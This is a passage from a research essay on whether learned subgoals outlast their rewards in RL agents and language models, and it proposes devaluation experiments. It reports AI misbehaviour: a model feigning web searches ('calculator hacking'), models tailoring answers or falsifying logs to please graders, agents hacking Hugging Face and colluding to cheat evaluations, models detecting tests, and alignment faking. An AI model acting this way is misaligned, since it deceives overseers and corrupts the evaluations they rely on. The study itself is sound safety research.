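| Kanitscheider and colleagues | 1 for the requested item, plus a small bonus for collecting any item | Bonus halves with each copy | Best version learned 82 items |
| Baker and colleagues | Between 1 and 8 for the expected quantity of each item, more for later items | Capped, except for diamonds and diamond pickaxes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
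| Hafner and colleagues | 1 for each of 12 items | None within an episode | Diamond in 0.4% of episodes |

Without the bonus, Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent learned to fetch only 17 items at least 5% of the time. The bonus raised this to 43, but it could also distract the agent from harder requests. The agent received 0.025 for the first copy of an item in an episode and half as much for each further copy. Picking up one of each of the 43 items would earn it about 1.08 in bonuses, slightly more than it got for fulfilling a request. If the request was for something it had never managed to make, gathering familiar items could easily earn more than attempting the request.

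The researchers then withdrew the bonus for each item once the agent could fetch it on request more than 10% of the time, and restored it if the success rate fell back. With this change, the agent learned to fetch about 70 items. Withdrawing milestone rewards seems to have helped it move on to other items, but the researchers also made the remaining bonuses ten times larger and ran each version only once.

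They counted the items the agent could fetch on request, which doesn't show whether it kept gathering familiar items after the bonus for them ended. The task probably discouraged that. The agent was sometimes told to fetch a sapling, but doing so wasted time on most other requests, so it had plenty of practice at leaving saplings alone.

Baker and colleagues gave much more reward for the early steps. In their scheme, the full quantity of every item up to an iron pickaxe earned 24, and three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe added 16. The agent received reward for up to eight logs, although five are enough to make every item on the list, and it rarely collected the other three. Each extra log earned only 1/8 and the agent had ten minutes, so skipping them may have been the best way to earn reward rather than a sign of restraint. The researchers also rewarded coal and torches because players use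 coal as fuel and torches for light, but the agent rarely used either for its purpose. If it gathered them anyway, the reward is enough to explain why.

DreamerV3 received a reward only for the first copy of each item, but it needed several copies of some items to reach the next milestone, so it learned to gather extra copies that earned no reward themselves. An agent that treats the item as a means would do this, but so would an agent that liked the item for its own sake. A later version, Dreamer 4, follows prompts for a series of intermediate tasks on its way to diamonds. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that practice inside its model of the game made it reach the milestones faster.

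None of these projects appears to have tested an agent after making a milestone useless, so their results don't answer the question. An experimenter could give a trained agent an iron pickaxe, place it next to a diamond, and see whether it still chops wood. With DreamerV3, the experimenter would also have to change the input that lists the largest number of each item the agent has held so far in the episode. Otherwise the agent might chop wood because that input indicated that it could still earn the reward for its first log.

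### Does later training remove what early training taught?

Designers who fade out a milestone reward hope that the rest of training will correct any bad effects. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* explains that with PIES, a fading method, the rewards should ideally reach zero early enough for the agent to still learn an optimal policy. Even then, according to *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the final network differs from the one that training without those rewards would have produced.

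Brown and Young (2026) found direct evidence that preferences can outlast the training that created them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. They then trained 96 agents for just as long on a second object. Afterwards they placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. Agents still favoured the colours and shapes from the first stage, even when the second object had neither.

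Their model of this process gives the agent a liking for each colour and shape, and values an object by adding up the likings for its features. In a simplified version, where the agent learns about every feature equally fast, training on an object changes the likings $w$ to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{v^* - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ has a 1 for each of the object's features and a 0 for every other feature, and $v^*$ is the object's target value in training.

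Suppose $v^* = 4$ and all the likings start at 0. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each. If the second object is a red ring, it starts with a value of 2 because the agent already likes red. Training on it adds the remaining 2, raising "red" to 3 and "ring" to 1. The red ring now has the intended value of 4, but the red cross has a value of 5. Given both, the agent would choose the red cross about 73% of the time, even though it trained on the ring more recently.

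The second-stage mazes contained no crosses, so nothing in that stage reduced the agent's preference for them. Brown and Young's second-stage mazes also lacked the old object and contained only the new one. If the old object had been there too, going to it first would have reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 for each extra step. The experiment therefore shows that an old preference can survive later training that doesn't penalize it, but not that it can survive a penalty.

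The order of the two stages also mattered less than this example suggests. A version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices nearly as well as the full model. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of objects. Neither object was a step towards the other, so the comparison with milestones is loose.

Early experience can also make later learning harder. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) report that agents tend to rely on early experience and ignore useful evidence that comes later. They attribute this to training on a growing store of past experience, which lets an agent fit its earliest episodes too closely. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved performance in Atari games and simulated control tasks. They measured performance, not goals, but an agent with this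 bias could be slow to learn that keys no longer help.

Stored experience can also keep a milestone reward in effect after the designer withdraws it. If the program saves each step with the reward it earned, the agent may keep learning from the old rewards for keys long after new keys have stopped earning anything. To prevent this, the designer would have to delete those steps or recalculate their rewards.

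Brown and Young think their results fit a broader problem called "loss of plasticity", in which a network becomes less able to learn new things after long training. When the second object shared a feature with the first, agents learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. In the example, the value of "ring" reached only 1, but it would have reached 2 if the agent had started with the red ring.

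There is also evidence that later training can quickly undo earlier learning. In one version of Kanitscheider and colleagues' curriculum, the program mostly requested items that the agent was getting better at fetching. At times it requested almost nothing but items found on the surface, and the agent nearly forgot how to fetch underground ones. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the program began to request underground items again, and the agent soon recovered the skill. The researchers concluded that much of it had stayed latent in the network.

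Baker and colleagues found a more lasting loss of skills. They normally penalized the agent for moving too far from the policy it had learned from videos. When they removed this penalty, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It had probably lost the skills for the later steps while learning the earlier ones. The penalty protects useful skills, but it could equally protect an existing unwanted attachment. The researchers weakened it over time, to roughly 14% of its original strength after about 4,000 rounds of training.

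These agents lost skills, and a learned goal might be easier or harder to remove than a skill. Still, the results are compatible with Brown and Young's. Later training can overwrite what an agent learned earlier if the new tasks change the same parts of the network, and may leave it intact if they don't. Whether withdrawing a key reward stops hoarding should therefore depend heavily on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose a designer withdraws the reward for the last 20,000 of 100,000 episodes, and one maze in a hundred has spare keys. The agent then has only 200 episodes in which it could learn that spare keys aren't worth fetching.

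The quick recovery of forgotten skills also suggests that an agent might stop hoarding keys but start again easily. An experimenter could check this by rewarding keys again and comparing the agent with one that had never received a key reward. If the first agent began hoarding much sooner, its early training would have had a lasting effect that an ordinary devaluation test did not detect. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have withdrawn a milestone reward and then tested whether agents still pursued the milestone when it was useless.

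Ngo and colleagues raise the concern that a much more capable agent, if it understood it was in training, might act as its developers wanted in order to keep a goal it had acquired earlier. Later training would then do little to correct that goal, because the agent would leave useless keys alone whenever it thought that taking them would lead to further training. The maze and Minecraft experiments can't show how likely this is, since nothing suggests that those agents understood they were in training.

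### Mazes that separate the goals

If later training corrects only the mistakes it exposes, designers need to know how many useless milestones to include. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and their co-authors studied this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, with agents that received no milestone rewards.

They call each maze a level, and compare a true goal, such as opening chests, with a proxy goal, such as both collecting keys and opening chests. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training on such levels doesn't push an agent to stop pursuing the proxy. A level is *$C$-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal.

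One such policy is enough, even if others do well. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese but heads for the top left corner of the maze. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, the mouse may or may not find it, so the level can expose the wrong goal but won't always do so.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share after deployment, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it may produce any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Theorem 1 shows that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal.

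For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02, and every level after deployment is distinguishing with $C = 0.5$. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss in training is at most 0.01. Training could produce this policy, although it will lose more than 0.5 on average after deployment. This is a precise version of premise 4, that an agent with the wrong goal can earn about as much in training as one with the right goal. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

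Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective. The *regret* of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the return it misses out on there:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return on the true goal. Instead of maximizing average return over a fixed mix of levels, training minimizes regret in whatever mix makes it largest. Another program, called the adversary, chooses that mix. The theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best by this standard also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after deployment, whatever mix of the same levels it meets.

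The proof relies on the policy being able to see which level it is in. A perfect policy could therefore have zero regret in every level, and an acceptable one can have regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any mix of levels the adversary might choose, including the mix after deployment. In the example, the agent would lose at most 0.02 after deployment instead of more than 0.5.

### Letting an adversary choose the mazes

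A real adversary can't search every possible maze or measure regret perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, with two methods that try to find levels where the agent has high regret.

Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) samples levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. It can reuse a rare level many times, but only after sampling it. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. In the main experiments, those changes could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

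Both methods require knowing how well the agent could have done. One way to estimate this is to take the best return that any version of the agent has achieved in that level during training. The other, which the researchers call an oracle, is to calculate the best possible return exactly. They could do this because their mazes were simple enough for a program to solve, but designers of more realistic tasks usually can't.

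The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels among the training levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, agents needed a surprisingly large share of these levels to learn the true goal.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese, usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
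| Find cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |
| Reach the coin in CoinRun | Move right | 2%, the smallest positive share tried |

The CoinRun result comes from Langosco and colleagues' earlier experiments, so the share needed there may be lower than 2%. Because tasks differ, designers can't apply a safe percentage from one task to another. In the dish task, ordinary training became only slightly more reliable when it ran for much longer, which gives some support to the argument that weak training pressure can correct a goal if it lasts.

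Half of the experiment proposed earlier for the key task, varying the share of mazes with spare keys, has now been done, at least for agents rewarded only for chests. Those agents stopped giving keys too much priority only once mazes with ten keys and three chests made up about a tenth of training. Nobody seems to have measured whether a plain bonus for keys raises the share needed. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.2 per key cut the reward lost by fetching a spare from about 0.18 to 0.02. If the average loss over all of training determines what agents learn, designers would need about nine times as many mazes with spare keys to discourage hoarding equally. This is a rough guess, since a network needn't respond to the average loss alone.

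ACCEL with exact regret did far better than ordinary training. In all three of the researchers' own tasks, it taught the agent the true goal at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. The adversary found these rare levels and made the agent train on them much more often. In a separate experiment, the researchers let ACCEL create distinguishing levels by changing existing ones, and the method could then prevent the problem even when the original mix had none.

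When ACCEL estimated regret from past returns, however, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and the agent wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one chest. Its true regret is 2 chests, but if it still opens one each time, its best past return equals its current return, so its estimated regret is 0. The adversary would discard the maze that best exposes the agent's mistake, and might instead keep a maze with three keys and ten chests where the agent once opened three chests and now averages 2.5.

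Chests are much rarer in the distinguishing mazes, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by luck, which would show what return was possible. Better adversaries might help, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding levels that expose a wrong goal. But such a system would have to recognize when the agent could have done better, which may be difficult when nobody knows what a good result looks like.

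### When designers can't build the right test

Designers can use Abdel Sadek and colleagues' approach without knowing in advance which proxy an agent might learn. But the approach assumes that training can include levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, and that the reward function is correct in those levels.

A plain milestone reward violates the second assumption. With the earlier bonus of 0.5 per key, an agent in a maze with ten keys and three chests earns 3.5 more if it collects the seven spare keys. An adversary that measures regret with this reward function would assign a regret of 3.5 to an agent that correctly leaves the spare keys, and would keep choosing such mazes until the agent learned to hoard. A designer who wants both milestone rewards and an adversarial curriculum can avoid this problem by measuring regret with the task's own reward or by using potential-based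 shaping.

It is reasonable to assume that designers can build separating levels for keys, since they only have to add more keys than chests. The assumption is much less reasonable for money, information or computing power. A designer can give an agent a task that needs no more money, but extra money might still help with a later task or protect against mistakes. If it does improve the agent's prospects, an agent that pursued only the true goal would collect it too, so designers can't tell from the task whether the agent wants money for any other reason. Designers could make leftover resources disappear when each task ends, but an agent trained this way might learn to ignore resources that are about to disappear and still hoard those it can keep.

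## Do language models keep behaviours that were rewarded as means?

Nobody could tell the maze agents that the spare keys opened nothing. A language model can read such a warning, or notice partway through a task that a tool has stopped helping, so its mistaken beliefs should be easier to distinguish from its goals. But it may also pick up a key just because its prompt, the text that sets out its task, reads like a game.

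Before reinforcement learning, developers train language models to predict enormous amounts of human text, in which people collect keys, save money and look things up. A model may therefore tend to pursue some subgoals before it has received any reward.

### Rewarding a search

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the next stage in general terms. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to write a long chain of thought before it answers, try different strategies and recognize its mistakes.

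Designers can add milestone rewards to this stage. A second model can score each step of a mathematical argument. A program can reward the model for calling a search tool, for putting its answer in a format that the program can check, or for passing eight out of ten tests on a programming task. Searches are the closest equivalent to keys, because a search is useful only for what it finds, whereas passing eight tests already completes part of the task.

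A small reward for searching can have a large effect, because of how some common training methods use rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training strengthens or weakens attempt $i$ in proportion to

$$g_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a search earns 0.1. The model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and fails every time, but it searches in four of them. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is also 0.05, so the attempts with a search get $+1$ and the others get $-1$. A reward of 0.001 per search would give exactly the same result. On problems that the model never solves, keeping the milestone reward small therefore offers no protection. (Some versions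 of the method leave out the division, and then the size does matter.)

Now suppose that, a ninth of the way through training, the model starts to solve such problems occasionally. In a group of eight attempts, one succeeds without searching, four fail after a search and three fail without one. The successful attempt gets about $+2.6$, the failed searches $-0.24$ and the other failures $-0.56$. Training now discourages failed searches, but less than failures without a search. The milestone reward influences training most on problems where searching hasn't yet led to an answer.

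This arithmetic explains how a model could learn to search too much, but it can't show whether the model would keep searching once the reward stopped or the searches became useless.

### A browser used as a calculator

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this "calculator hacking". They knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations with the models they studied, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it was also the most frequent of the misaligned behaviours the company plotted.

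The behaviour was still rare in later models. Williams and colleagues found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. These rates include many conversations in which the model had no reason to use a browser, so they don't show how often it misused the browser when it had the chance.

The researchers had developed a way to look for such behaviour before a model's release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. Other models then searched the new replies for problems. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that this audit would have caught calculator hacking before release. But when they used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4, their estimate of 1.7 per 100,000 was about 21 times too low. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the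 real one. A devaluation test for tool use could go wrong in the same way if its tools don't behave like those the model normally has.

Calculator hacking looks like a case of a model pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose. Searches are useful for the information they return, but the model was calling the browser without getting any. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that the model gets reward in a way its designers didn't intend. If training rewarded browser calls because searches usually help, the model could have learned to make the calls without searching.

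However, neither account identifies the reward responsible. The system card for GPT-5.4 lists what is apparently the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model may instead have learned to avoid citing sources and used the browser call to do so. The increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 doesn't settle the matter, because it compares two models rather than one model before and after a reward ended.

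### Goblins without the reward

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. In training, a reward meant to encourage this style tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward scored answers with those words higher than answers to the same problem without them in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

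After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Later, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Its responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 30 per thousand Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 0.1 to 0.3 per thousand other answers. The absolute increase would be much smaller, but the behaviour had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded.

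OpenAI found a likely way for the habit to spread further. Developers often train a model on examples written by earlier models. Once goblins had become common in a model's answers, some of those answers ended up in the training examples, and the next model learned the habit by imitation. The company found many examples mentioning goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

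This case doesn't clearly show a behaviour outlasting its reward. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause of the behaviour, so the faulty reward may still have been in use. Old answers in the training examples can also keep a behaviour going after its reward ends, as stored experience can.

There is also little reason to think the model had a goal of mentioning goblins for its own sake. Creature words appeared alongside the playfulness that the designers were trying to reward, much as the right-hand end of the level coincided with the coin in CoinRun. A model with that goal might steer a conversation about tax towards folklore, but OpenAI describes goblins turning up in metaphors, as one would expect from a verbal habit.

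OpenAI dealt with the problem in its coding tool partly by adding an instruction to the prompt, and it published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references. The tendency was therefore still in the weights, and a test that included the instruction could have missed it.

### Picking up useless keys

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most similar to the maze experiments, reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with public weights, a grid drawn in text. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to walk over a key to open the door. In another, the researchers removed the door and left the key.

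| | Key and door | Key without a door |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Runs in which the model took the key | 100% | 17% |

The model left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door. That is much better than the maze agents did after training with scarce keys, and the researchers hadn't trained the language model on these grids. But the model did seem drawn to the key, since 75% of its few suboptimal moves went towards it. Some wrong moves would go that way by chance, so the figure would be more informative next to the share expected from random mistakes.

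A third version gave the model two equally short routes to the goal, one of which went through a square containing a useless key. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. Collecting it didn't lengthen the route, so this version could reveal a preference too weak to justify a detour. Arghal and colleagues paired each run with one on the same grid without the key, and found that the routes often differed. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with 100 pairs of runs, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

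Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt may conflict with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The experiment had no comparison model without such associations, and nobody has shown that GPT-OSS-20B was ever rewarded for collecting keys. The model could have learned the association from text alone. If so, this result, like those from the maze agents, doesn't show what a milestone reward would add.

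The model could also have been mistaken about the grid. In the same study, the researchers trained a probe on simpler grids, without keys, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its internal activity. The recovered maps placed the model and the goal roughly correctly but were imprecise about walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. A model with such an imprecise map might fetch a key because the map doesn't clearly show that there is no door.

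To separate these explanations, an experimenter could ask the model, before it moves, whether the grid contains a door. If the model answers correctly and still fetches the key, it is less likely to have misread the grid. Running the test on versions of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning would show which stage of training produced the attraction to the key. The experimenter could also rename the key "object K", since an attraction learned from stories and games should weaken without the word "key".

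### Learning what the grader wants

Language models have another reason to repeat a rewarded step, which the maze agents almost certainly lacked. A model can form beliefs about what its grader (the program or model that scores its work) rewards, and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

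To measure the tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain way of writing a loop in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Writing $f$ for the first way of writing the loop, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the leadership, they define

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

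The subscripts show what each party prefers, and $\neg f$ is the alternative. If the first copy uses $f$ in 90% of its programs and the second in 15%, the gap is 75 percentage points. A model that was unaffected by both parties would have a gap near 0, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. In tests where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a log, the later version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

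They also measured models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to exploit loopholes in their tasks. For a model based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap rose from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less for a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the behaviour less fully. So learning to cheat on some tasks can make a model more responsive to graders on others, including harmless questions of coding style.

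Here, too, rewarded behaviour spreads although no means has become an end. If a model searches because it thinks graders like searches, searching is still a means, and the model should stop once it believes graders have changed their minds. Approval might be the model's terminal goal or a means of avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues note that their definition doesn't distinguish the two. They add that a model can exploit loopholes by following a narrow rule, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without thinking about reward.

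They also warn, citing earlier work by Denison and by MacDiarmid, that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes graders reward, without changing its preferences. A reward-seeking model could therefore stop making useless searches in training and resume them wherever it expected a different grader.

Motives are hard to establish even in a serious incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their cautious reading, quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, was that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how an automated scorer worked.

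### A devaluation test that controls the prompt

Telling a model that its search tool returns nothing, then checking whether it still searches, gives results that are hard to interpret. The model may stop because it takes the statement as an instruction not to search, or continue because it is playing the part of a diligent researcher. Asking it why it searched doesn't help much, because the goal it states can have little to do with what produced the behaviour.

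The model may also recognize that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI separately found that models came to reason more about how a task is graded or overseen during some capabilities-focused training. A model that infers what the experimenter is looking for might avoid the useless tool for that reason.

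A better test would compare models that differ only in which milestone earned reward, much as Højmark and colleagues compare models that differ only in their beliefs. An experimenter could train two copies of one model on research tasks where searching and taking notes both help. One copy would get a milestone reward for searches and the other for notes. The experimenter would then withdraw both milestone rewards and train on the final reward alone until the copies do equally well.

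Both copies then face the same prompts in tasks where searching is useless. If the first searches in 30% of them and the second in 10%, the difference must come from the earlier reward or from chance, so the experimenter would need several pairs of copies. Any role that the prompt suggests, and any habit of searching that the model learned from human text, should affect both copies about equally. The reverse comparison, in tasks where notes are useless, would check whether the result is specific to searching.

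The experimenter would still have to find out why the first copy searches more. Changing one thing at a time would help.

| Why the model searches | The prompt suggests another role | It believes graders penalize searches | It knows that searches return nothing | The tool works in an unfamiliar way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To play a role | Changes | Little change | Depends on the role | Finds a way to search |
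| To please graders | Little change | Stops | Continues if it expects reward | Finds a way to search |
| It thinks searching helps | Little change | Little change | Stops | Finds a way to search |
| Habit | Little change | Little change | Continues | Often fails |
| For its own sake | Little change | Little change | Continues | Finds a way to search |

These predictions assume that a model has only one of these reasons, but a real model could have several at once. The experimenter should instil the beliefs in the middle columns through further training on invented documents rather than through the prompt because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, models can distrust claims they read in a prompt. The experimenter would also have to check that the model held each belief, since a model that kept searching might simply not have believed the documents.

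Real conversations would make better test material than puzzles because the model is less likely to think they are a test. Each search should also have a downside, such as using up part of a limited budget. Without one, a model that occasionally checks a useless tool is hardly doing anything wrong, and might sensibly be checking whether the tool is still broken.

The experiment should also vary how searching becomes useless. If the tool returns nothing, even a model whose terminal goal is getting information will stop using it. In a second version, the tool should therefore return accurate, new information that is irrelevant to the task. If a model stopped using the empty tool but kept giving up reward for irrelevant facts, its terminal goal would be getting information rather than searching. Information, unlike a key, is useful in almost every task a developer might train on.
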